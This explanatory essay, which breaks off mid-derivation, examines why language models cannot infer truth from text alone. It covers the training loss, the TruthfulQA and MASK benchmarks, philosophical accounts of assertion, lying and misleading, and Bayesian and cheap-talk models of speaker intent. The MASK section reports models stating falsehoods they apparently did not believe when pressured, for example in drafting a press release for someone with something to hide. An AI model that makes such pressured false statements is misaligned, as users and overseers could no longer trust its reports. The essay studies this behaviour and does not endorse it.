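# Truth, speaker intent and persuasion: why a language model cannot simply read off what is true from text

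## What does a language model learn from text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of mostly human writing, including encyclopedias, novels, advertisements and forum arguments. Many of the writers were reporting what they knew, but many others were selling something, telling a story, trying to win an argument or lying.

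The text a language model learns from is a record of what people chose to say. It is often a good guide to how things are, but sometimes a very bad one. The question is how much a model trained on it can get right about the world. This matters because people now ask these models medical and legal questions, and they want the true answer even when it differs from the usual one.

### Predicting the next token

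*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains how a language model works using the words "Mike Trout plays for the". The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in a series then recomputes every token's numbers, drawing on the tokens before it. The last layer produces, for every token in the vocabulary, a probability that it comes next, and a good model gives a high probability to "Angels", Trout's baseball team. To produce new text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

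During training the true continuation is already there in the text, so the program can score each prediction. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The losses of the single tokens add up to the loss of the passage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the average over all training text as

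$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

where $x$ is a piece of text, $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from, and $\hat p$ is the model's own distribution. Training adjusts the weights, the many numbers inside the network, so as to bring this average down.

The loss formula depends only on the text and the probability the model gave to it, not on whether the text is true. If two worlds had identical libraries, but some claim in the books were true in one world and false in the other, any given model would have the same loss in both, and the same training run would end with the same weights.

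A little algebra shows where the loss leads. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of writers finish a certain sentence with a mistake, and the rest finish it correctly. If the model gives the mistake probability $a$, its average loss on that word is

$$-q\log a-(1-q)\log(1-a)$$

which is smallest at $a=q$. When 60% of writers get it wrong, the best possible predictor puts 60% on the wrong word. More data or a larger network will bring a model closer to 60%. Neither gives it any reason to go to zero.

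### Written, believed, true

Suppose that 100 texts contain the words "Cracking your knuckles causes", and 60 of them continue with "arthritis". Of those 60 writers, 30 believe the claim. The others are parents who want the noise to stop, a novelist writing dialogue for a grandmother, and doctors who repeat the myth to refute it.

So the probability that someone writes the sentence, given its opening, is 0.6. The probability that its writer believes it is 0.5. The probability that it is true depends on what happens in finger joints, and is low. Only the first probability affects the training loss. If all sixty writers changed their minds about knuckles but their texts stayed the same, a model would learn the same thing from them. A statement's rarity in text doesn't show that it is false, either. Hardly anyone writes that their neighbour has two elbows, although it is usually true.

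A language model completes factual and fictional text in the same way, by supplying a likely continuation. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the examples of "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which leads to "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which leads to "the Shire". The first completion is correct because of a real event, while the second is correct only within Tolkien's novels. A third prompt, "Twinkle twinkle", leads to "little star", which is hardly a claim about anything. Shanahan calls these differences "invisible" at the level of predicting likely continuations.

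He also draws the stronger conclusion that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This does not follow from the loss formula, which shows what training selects for but not what mechanisms a network develops to achieve it. Texts about the Moon landing and texts about the Shire differ in many ways, and a network that treated them alike would predict both worse. Levinstein and Herrmann object on similar grounds, arguing that systems often need to track the truth to do something else well, and that whether a given language model does so is largely a matter for experiment.

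Shanahan later softened a common reading of his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he writes that he never meant to rule out beliefs in systems built on language models. He was concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate. It is a poor fit for a passive function from text to probabilities, and a better fit for a system that can check by looking whether a nearby pot is full of water.

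### From text predictor to assistant

Developers call the training described so far pretraining, and the resulting model a base model. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on results that a program can check.

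The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the finished assistant is not just the original predictor with a filter on top. He accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of the mechanism but not as a full account of the products. A product can also give the model tools. GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

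Post-training also adds a judgement of the model's answers by a person or a program, which the pretraining loss lacks. This judgement may not always follow the truth, but according to Kalai and colleagues, post-training reduces the rate at which models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Copying people's mistakes is only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary pretraining would lead a base model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their main example is birthdays. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it, and one mention is usually too few. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

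Here, a truthful speaker is one who says what is true, and an honest speaker is one who says what they believe. Someone who was taught the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but not truthful. A liar who is mistaken about the facts can be truthful by accident.

Models can also be accurate without being honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models in situations that pushed them towards a false statement, such as drafting a press release for someone with something to hide. It then asked each model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, treated a consistent answer as the model's belief, and compared that belief with what the model had written under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). These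 models date from early 2025 or before, and the study builds the intent to deceive into its scenarios without testing for it, so "lying" is a slightly strong word for what the models did. The result is still a reason not to treat a score for correct answers as a score for honesty.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure how imitating text affects a model's truthfulness. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on topics including knuckle-cracking, law, health and conspiracy theories. The questions test for imitative falsehoods, which Lin, Hilton and Evans define as false answers that have a high likelihood on the model's training distribution.

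They contrast imitative falsehoods with plain incompetence. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone writes 14,812 as the answer, so a model that predicts text better will make that error less often. But it should produce imitative falsehoods more often.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that answered every question with "No comment" would therefore score 100%, so they also scored whether answers were informative. The best version of GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. It gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person.

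The test became famous for finding that larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In GPT-Neo/J, an openly available family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the correct but useless answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

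Lin and colleagues had tested many of their questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, so this result may only have shown that they had collected wordings that confused it. As a control, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, and GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering, showed the same trend. These findings are decent evidence for imitation, although Lin and colleagues concede that a subtler weakness, related to meaning rather than wording, is harder to rule out.

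The trend did not last. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Lin and colleagues report that the most capable models now often score highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest they tested and now several generations old, was probably close to human level. Post-training accounts for part of the gain, since base models score well below assistants of similar general ability. But base models had also begun to improve with size, which is harder to reconcile with the 2021 account.

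One plausible explanation is that the best prediction depends on context. A serious question about knuckles in a quiz format looks more like text that corrects the myth than text that repeats it, and a stronger model is better at telling the two apart. If so, the algebra about the 60% still holds, but the relevant percentage is the share among writers in that setting, and in some settings most writers are right.

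In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report that contemporary models are approaching the human baseline on the current version of TruthfulQA, but it is less clear what a high score now means. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Lin and colleagues responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues then found that six surface features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, were enough to tell the true answers from the false with 68.9% accuracy, again without the question. According to the paper's project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval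 Systems* (2026) also notes evidence that test questions have leaked into training data.

In a further experiment, Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones, using the numbers that various language models compute for each answer. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one and the true answer was a bare assertion. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, picked the true answer 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned largely how true answers tend to sound, even though its training examples were correctly labeled as true or false, which pretraining text is not.

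### Two claims to keep apart

All this supports the thesis that a language model cannot read truth directly off text. A sentence's probability depends on whether it is true, but also on who talks about the subject and what they want from their readers. To infer from that probability whether the sentence is true, a model must know something about the speakers or check the claim against something other than what people say.

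Text still carries information about truth. The example of the two worlds kept the library fixed while the facts changed, but real libraries change with the facts. If Burundi lay north of Rwanda, the atlases, bus timetables and war reporting would all be different. Much of what people write depends on how things are, so a system can predict their writing better by getting those things right. For example, most people who print the product of 1241 and 123 have calculated it correctly, so the most reliable way to predict the next digits is to multiply the numbers.

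## How do asserting, arguing and lying differ?

A villager advising a visitor, a man selling the house beside the well and a character in a novel about cholera can all say "The well is clean." The claim is the same each time, but the speakers are doing different things with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes the philosopher Charles Peirce's point that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about a proposition without changing it. A reader who wants to know about the water has to work out what the speaker was trying to do.

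### Spots and bus bells

If a child's spots mean measles, the child has measles. The philosopher H. P. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, calls this natural meaning and contrasts it with non-natural meaning. In his example of the latter, three rings of a bus's bell meant that the bus was full, even if the conductor had made a mistake and it wasn't. Sentences also have non-natural meaning, so "The well is clean" means the same thing whether or not the well is poisoned.

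Grice then argued that meaning something in this way takes more than trying to make someone believe it. If I leave your handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect you, I have not told the detective anything. Doing this openly is not enough either. Herod had the head of John the Baptist brought to Salome, and wanted her to see both that John was dead and that Herod intended her to know it, but he didn't tell her that John was dead.

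His solution comes from comparing a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, Mr X will reach the same conclusions as if he had found it lying on the floor. A drawing of the same scene will worry him only if he thinks the person who drew it is trying to inform him and not just doodling. So, roughly, to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to produce a belief by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

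Mr X can believe the photograph without trusting anyone, but to believe the drawing he has to trust the person who drew it. A written sentence is like the drawing. The fact that somebody wrote it is more like the spots, because it has causes that a reader can infer. The writer may have written it because the well was clean, or because the owner wanted to sell the house.

### Implying without saying

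Much of what people communicate is not in their words. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice explains this with the cooperative principle, which holds that people in a conversation normally expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires. He lists more specific maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

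In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but his remark would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver can infer that he thinks it may be open. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

Another example is a tutor's reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The tutor chose to write, so he isn't refusing to help. He taught the pupil, so he must know more than this, and he knows that the employer wants more. The employer concludes that the tutor would rather not say in writing that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

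The tutor breaks the maxim of Quantity so openly that the employer looks for a reason. Grice calls this flouting the maxim. A speaker can also break a maxim quietly, and is then liable to mislead. The words may be the same in both cases, so to understand the tutor's message, the employer has to know what the tutor knew and what the letter was for.

An implicature can be false even when the sentence that carries it is true. There may be a garage round the corner, as the speaker says, but it may have closed years ago. A speaker can also cancel an implicature, for example by adding "but I think it's shut". Grice concedes that he wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information as effectively as possible. He calls this too narrow, because people also talk to influence what others do.

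### What an assertion requires

To assert a claim is to present it as true and take responsibility for it. Philosophers disagree about what this involves, and since the 1990s most have asked what rule a proper assertion must satisfy. Someone who breaks the rule has still asserted something, which is why a lie can be an assertion.

Timothy Williamson argues that one must assert only what one knows. This rule explains why "How do you know?" is a fair response to most assertions. It also explains why it is odd to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" before anyone has seen the lottery result, even if there were a million tickets and the statement is almost certainly true.

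People can do everything right and still be wrong. Suppose you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, not knowing that thieves have just taken it. You did not know that you had a cat at home, because it was false, but it seems harsh to call your statement improper. Williamson replies that you broke the rule against asserting what you don't know, but did so reasonably. Keith DeRose similarly separates what the rule permits from what a speaker deserves blame for.

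Other philosophers propose that you must assert only what is true. This gives an even stranger result in the cat case, because the proper answer would have been "I have no cat at home", which you would have thought was a lie. Defenders again use DeRose's distinction and reply that the answer would have satisfied the rule, but you would have deserved no credit for it. Critics say that if the rule depends this heavily on excuses, it would be simpler to build them into it.

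Kent Bach defends a weaker rule, which is to assert only what one believes. This rule seems to let people assert any hunch they believe. Those who favour it reply that belief has its own standard, so an assertion based on a hunch is faulty because the underlying belief is faulty.

Jennifer Lackey argues that speakers need good grounds for what they assert but need not believe it. In her example, Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe it, but she seems right to say it. One objection is that Lackey's rule permits false assertions made on good grounds. Neri Marsili replies that such an assertion breaks no rule but fails to achieve its aim, which is to describe the world as it is. Stella's case also shows that a sentence can be good evidence for a claim without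 being good evidence that the speaker believes it.

Researchers have tested some of these disagreements experimentally. John Turri told people about Maria, a watch collector who wrongly thinks she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one. He asked whether Maria should tell a guest that she has one, and people overwhelmingly said no, which favours the rules that require truth. But in Turri's story, Maria also knew that her inventory was sometimes wrong. When Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel removed that detail and asked whether Maria was permitted to say she had one, most people said yes, which favours the rule that requires good grounds. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann then found that people had taken Turri's "should" to be about what would serve Maria's aims, not what she was allowed to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the later studies as favouring good grounds over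 knowledge or truth, but does not treat the matter as settled.

Other theories explain assertion by the responsibility a speaker takes on for a claim. According to Robert Brandom, someone who asserts a claim takes on a duty to defend it against legitimate challenges and allows the hearer to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker may refer a challenge to the person they heard the claim from, and can escape the duty only by withdrawing the claim.

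Peter Pagin objects that a person can take on the commitment without making the assertion. He imagines someone who solemnly declares that he is committing himself to the existence of black swans. The declaration seems to be about the speaker, not about swans. MacFarlane and Manuel García-Carpintero answer that people can assert more than they literally say, so the speaker has also asserted that there are black swans.

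Commitments are more useful to a reader than rules. A rule about proper assertion makes a text reliable only if the writer followed it, whereas a commitment gives the writer a reason to be careful. A surgeon who can lose her job over a false sentence in a report she signed has more reason to be careful than an anonymous commenter who can delete the account.

Pagin holds that a speaker normally makes an assertion partly because it is true, in that she believes the sentence and says it for that reason. This is only the default, and liars rely on their hearers to assume it.

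### Lying, with and without deceit

No definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that a liar tells another person something he believes to be false, intending that person to think it true. The lie does not have to succeed, so a schoolgirl who knows she has homework and tries to convince her parents that she has none is lying even if they don't believe her.

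A lie doesn't have to be false on this definition either. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta believes his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding with cousins. To protect him, Ibbieta tells his interrogators that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris has in fact moved there, and the soldiers find him. Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. Some philosophers and the Oxford English Dictionary do require a lie to be false.

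The main dispute is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated in an exam and denies it to the dean, who only punishes students who confess. The dean knows that the student cheated, and the student may even be glad that the dean knows. The student is not trying to convince anyone, yet he seems to be lying. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie.

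Carson and several others conclude that lying does not require an intention to deceive, so they need another way to distinguish liars from actors, who also say things they believe to be false. Carson says that a liar, unlike an actor, guarantees that the statement is true. Andreas Stokke says that a liar asserts the statement, which means proposing to add it to the common ground, the set of claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation. For example, a student who lies about cheating in a meeting wants the meeting to proceed on the basis that he did not cheat.

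Critics reply that people can accept a claim for the sake of conversation while only pretending that it is true. Two party guests might keep talking about "the man drinking a martini" when both know he is drinking something else. It is also hard to see how the student can guarantee something that both people in the room know is false.

Defenders of the traditional view have other ways to deal with the case. Lackey loosens the requirement so that trying to conceal information is enough. Harris, in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, argues that some of these speakers are irrationally trying to deceive. That might fit a toddler with chocolate on his face, but it doesn't fit Carson's student very well, because he has a good reason for what he does.

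Roy Sorensen, who agrees with Carson about deceit, thinks that even a bald-faced lie has to be plausible to someone who has nothing else to go on. The dean has seen the evidence, so the denial does not fool him, but it could easily fool a stranger who reads the minutes of the meeting.

### Misleading with the truth

John asks his girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. "Valentino's been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks," she replies. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Mary has exploited the maxim of relevance to mislead John. He assumes that her remark answers his question, so he takes it to mean no.

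On most definitions Mary is misleading John, not lying to him, because she has said nothing she believes is false. Some philosophers, including Jörg Meibauer, would count the false implicature as a lie. The ordinary distinction is still worth keeping because it depends on what Mary has committed herself to, and she could stand by every word if John found out. Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" worked in a similar way, by using the present tense to suggest something about the past. Someone who checked these sentences one at a time would find no false statements.

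A speaker can deceive by telling the truth to someone who expects a lie. In an old joke, Pavel tells Trofim that he is travelling to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel said Pinsk to make him think he was going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk.

### Not caring either way

Ibbieta and Mary both pay close attention to the facts, even if only to hide them from other people. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, describes speakers who do not. He says the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are" (quoted in Reitsma, 2025, *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*). Frankfurt thinks a person has to believe he knows the truth in order to lie, but not in order to bullshit. For example, a guest who talks at length about a country he has never visited may be right or wrong, but he only cares about sounding well travelled.

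Frankfurt regarded bullshit as a greater enemy of the truth than lying, and it can indeed be less useful as evidence. If a reader knows that a well-informed speaker is lying about a yes-or-no question, the reader can believe the opposite. The reader can't infer the answer from bullshit, because the speaker would have said the same thing whatever the answer was.

The line between bullshit and lying isn't entirely clear. Carson counts it as a lie to guarantee that something is true when you don't believe it, even if you don't think it's false either, so a good deal of bullshit would count as lying. Whether a language model's output is bullshit, as it can seem to be, depends on what post-training does to the model.

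### Arguing

Someone who argues offers some claims, the premises, as reasons for another, the conclusion. She may assert the premises, but she doesn't have to. A mathematician proving that $\sqrt2$ is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is, say $\sqrt2=a/b$ in lowest terms. Squaring gives $a^2=2b^2$, so $a$ is even. Writing $a=2c$ gives $b^2=2c^2$, so $b$ is even too. But then $a/b$ was not in lowest terms. The mathematician knew the first line of the proof was false when she wrote it. She asserts only that the later lines follow from it and, at the end, that no such fraction exists.

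Everyday arguments do the same on a smaller scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not said that it is raining. A defence lawyer who says "Even if my client was in the house, he could not have opened the safe" has granted for the sake of argument that he was in the house, without admitting it.

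The lawyer may also assert only true premises and still not believe her conclusion. For example, a neighbour may have seen her client in a pub at ten o'clock, but the client's fingerprints are on the safe, and she talks only about the pub. She is not lying, and in court she may not even be misleading anyone, because the jurors know that her job is to make the best case for her client and that the prosecutor will bring up the fingerprints.

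The employer could learn something from the tutor's silence about philosophy because he expected the tutor to mention it. Nobody expects the defence lawyer to mention the fingerprints, so a juror can't draw a similar conclusion from her silence. But if a website reprints her speech as an account of what happened that night, the same true sentences will mislead its readers. How badly they mislead will depend on how much material she had to choose from.

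Arguing is also different from persuading. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, noticed that people can say "I argue that" but not "I convince you that". A speaker can argue on her own, but whether she convinces anyone depends on the audience. It is also possible to persuade people without arguments, as most perfume advertisements do.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber believe that ordinary reasoning is more like a lawyer's than it seems. According to their argumentative theory, human reasoning evolved mainly to produce persuasive arguments and to judge other people's. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) they write that "most reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations". Piwek (2024) quotes this remark in *Are conversational large language models speakers?* when discussing how far intentions explain speech. The theory would explain why people easily find reasons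 for their own side but are pickier about everyone else's. It would also explain why groups often solve logic puzzles that most of their members get wrong alone.

Critics object that none of this settles what reasoning evolved for. People also reason alone, when planning a journey or working out why a trap failed, and getting it right matters then too. Their preference for their own side could be a side effect of how memory works, since reasons for what they already believe come to mind first. Mercier and Sperber answer that people who reason alone often become more convinced of what they already thought.

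The evolutionary claim is hard to test, but there is much better evidence that arguments are one-sided. One-sided arguments still have some value as evidence. A speaker who wants to persuade a sceptical audience has to find reasons that hold up under questioning, and true reasons tend to hold up longer. The reasons in an essay written for people who already agree have not been tested in this way.

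### Sentences that nobody asserts

Donald Davidson argued that no mark could show which sentences a writer means to assert, because actors would use it on stage and liars would use it too. Readers have to judge from the context whether a sentence is meant as an assertion.

A reader who misses irony can take a claim to mean its opposite. In one of Grice's examples, a man whose friend has betrayed a secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend." His audience knows about the betrayal and understands that he means the opposite, but a reader who doesn't know about it sees only a compliment. The irony in "Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy" is easier to recognize because the necessary background is common knowledge.

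A speaker can use irony to deceive. Yin has no girlfriend but wants people to think he does. When his friend Bolin, who suspects a secret romance, asks about it, Yin says sarcastically, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend." The traditional definition counts this as a lie, but definitions that require an assertion do not, because Yin did not assert that he has a girlfriend.

Actors and novelists also use declarative sentences without asserting them. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" represents a character as asserting it, and the audience shouldn't conclude anything about the actor's own career. Fiction still contains many facts. A novelist who sends her detective to Paddington will usually put the station in London, but she hasn't promised to and may move it if the plot requires.

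A person who quotes a sentence asserts that somebody said it. A newspaper that prints "The well is clean, said the mayor" is responsible for whether the mayor said this, not whether the well is clean. A later writer can easily turn this correct report into a false assertion by dropping "said the mayor". Some sentences have an understood meaning that differs from their literal one. When a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", both may understand this to mean that Madam does not want to see him.

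The table below returns to the well. In every row somebody says or writes that it is clean.

| Speaker | Aim | Commits to | What the words are evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion: a villager answers a visitor | To inform her | The well being clean, and giving grounds if she asks | His belief, and a clean well if he is in a position to know |
| Lie: a house seller who has seen a bad test result tells a buyer | To make the buyer believe it | The same as the villager | The seller's interest in the sale |
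| Bald-faced lie: a mayor says it at an inquiry where everyone has the test result | To avoid an admission on the record | The same, if this counts as an assertion | What an admission would cost him |
| Misleading: a landlord says it when a tenant asks about the tap water, which comes from the river | To make her think the tap water is safe | The well being clean, which is true | A clean well, but not safe tap water |
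| Bullshit: an estate agent says it without having looked into it | To keep the viewing cheerful | The same as the villager | What buyers like to hear |
| Advocacy: a factory's lawyer picks it from a list of test results | To win the case | The well being clean, but not her own belief in the factory's innocence | One good result, from a list that may contain bad ones |
| Supposition: a doctor says "Suppose the well is clean; then it was the milk" | To see what follows | Only the step from the well to the milk | Which explanations she is considering |
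| Granting: an opponent says "Fine, the well is clean, but you poisoned the river" | To argue about the river instead | The river being poisoned | His not needing the point about the well |
| Irony: a walker says it on finding a dead sheep in the water | To convey that it is filthy | The well not being clean | A dirty well |
| Fiction: a novelist gives the line to an innkeeper | To tell a story | Nothing about any real well | What she thinks an innkeeper might say |
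| Quotation: a reporter attributes it to the mayor | To report what the mayor said | The mayor having said it | The mayor's statement, and only through it the well |

Some of these speakers leave clues in the text. The doctor says "suppose", the reporter names the mayor, and the novel is labelled as fiction on its title page. The seller has an incentive to write exactly what the villager would have written, so the clues to his lie have to come from who he is, what he stands to gain and what the laboratory found.

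## How does a speaker's aim change what a passage shows?

A villager and a house seller can both write "The well is clean", but a reader should trust the villager more. The reader can work out how much more with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To use it, the reader has to ask what each would have written if the well had been dirty.

### The tester and the advertiser

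Suppose that a new drug either works or doesn't, and that a reader who knows nothing else about it gives it a probability of 0.5 of working. She then comes across the words "It works." If $W$ stands for the drug working and $S$ for the speaker saying that it does, Bayes' rule is

$$P(W\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(S\mid W)\,P(W)+P(S\mid \text{not }W)\,P(\text{not }W)}$$

If the speaker is a tester, he has tried the drug on patients and reports what he found. His tests are good but not perfect, so he says "It works" with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. After he says "It works", the probability that the drug works is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9.

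An advertiser says "It works" with probability 0.99 whether or not the drug works, because one campaign in a hundred falls through for reasons unrelated to the drug. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.495/(0.495 + 0.495) = 0.5 that the drug works. The reader learns that someone is advertising the drug but learns nothing about whether it works.

A shortcut is to divide the probability of the statement if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds. The tester's ratio is 9, so even odds become nine to one. The advertiser's ratio is 1 because he would write the same sentence whether or not it was true, so the odds don't change. His sentence may well be true, and he may believe it.

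The table adds a few other speakers, all of whom say "It works" about the same drug.

| Speaker | Says it if the drug works | Says it if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Advertiser | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cautious regulator | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.97 |
| Well-informed liar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
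| Unidentified (20% testers, 80% advertisers) | 0.972 | 0.812 | 1.2 | 0.545 |

The regulator says nothing about most drugs that work, but her approval is stronger evidence than the tester's that a drug works, because she hardly ever approves one that doesn't.

The last row is the usual situation with a large collection of text. If testers write 20% of the passages about a drug and advertisers write the other 80%, then the share of passages that praise a useless drug is

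$$0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.99=0.812$$

For a drug that works, the share of passages that praise it is 0.972, only slightly higher than for a useless one. Praise from an unidentified speaker therefore raises the probability that the drug works from 0.5 to about 0.545. A language model that predicted these passages perfectly, without any clue to who wrote them, would produce praise for the useless drug 81.2% of the time.

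The words "It doesn't work", by contrast, appear in 18.8% of passages about a useless drug and 2.8% of passages about a good one, so a single criticism lowers the probability that the drug is good to 0.13. Advertisers almost never write such things, so the critic is probably a tester.

Clues to the speaker's identity can also make some of the praise more informative. Suppose that half of all testers list the side effects, whatever they found, but only one advertiser in twenty does. Then 71% of passages with such a list come from testers, and praise in one of them raises the probability to 0.72. If advertisers notice this and start to list side effects as often as testers do, the list no longer distinguishes the two groups and the probability drops back to 0.545.

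### Talk that costs nothing

The tester and the advertiser had fixed habits, but most speakers adapt to their audience, and a sensible audience allows for this. Game theorists deal with this mutual adjustment by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Cheap talk is a claim that a speaker can make freely and nobody can check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome. They found that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

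A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version in which a policy adviser speaks to a decision maker. The same numbers fit a drug company's representative who is visiting a doctor. He knows what share $t$ of her patients would benefit from a drug. She knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After listening to him, she prescribes the drug to a share $y$ of her patients. Their payoffs are

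$$U_{\text{doctor}}=-(y-t)^2 \qquad U_{\text{rep}}=-(y-t-b)^2$$

so the doctor wants $y$ to equal $t$, and the representative wants it to be higher by an amount $b$, his bias. With a bias of 0.1, he would like her to give the drug to 50% of her patients when 40% would benefit. He doesn't want her to give it to everyone, and they agree that she should prescribe more of it when more patients need it.

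He still can't just tell her the number, because if she believed him, he would do best to add 0.1 to it. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and he would then add 0.2. They would keep adjusting to each other in this way, so she couldn't rely on any exact figure he gave.

A vaguer message can. Suppose that he says "few" when $t$ is below some threshold $t_1$ and "many" when it is above. After "few", the doctor's best guess is the middle of the lower range, $t_1/2$, and after "many" it is the middle of the upper range, $(1+t_1)/2$. For him to have no reason to cheat, he must be indifferent between the two words when $t$ is exactly at the threshold. The share he wants at that point is $t_1+b$, so this has to lie halfway between the doctor's two responses:

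$$t_1+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_1}{2}+\frac{1+t_1}{2}\right)\quad\text{which gives}\quad t_1=\frac12-2b$$

At a bias of 0.1 the threshold is 30%, and the doctor prescribes to 15% of her patients after "few" and 65% after "many". If the true share is 29%, the representative would like her to prescribe to 39%. His only way to exaggerate is to say "many", which would overshoot by 26 points. "Few" falls short by 24, so he says "few".

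The words "few" and "many" mean different things to the doctor depending on his bias.

| Bias | True share if he says "few" | True share if he says "many" | She prescribes after "many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (and only two words allowed) | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3 | Above 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | Below 0.1 | Above 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | Could be anything | Could be anything | 0.5 |

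As the bias grows, "many" becomes nearly uninformative, while "few" becomes very precise. This fits the common-sense rule that people are most believable when they say something against their own interest. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the threshold would be zero or below, so "few" would cover nothing. The doctor then does best to ignore the representative.

He could try to use three words, or more. The same indifference condition applies at every boundary, and it makes each range longer than the one below it by $4b$. If there are $k$ ranges and the lowest has length $d$, their lengths add up to

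$$kd+2bk(k-1)=1$$

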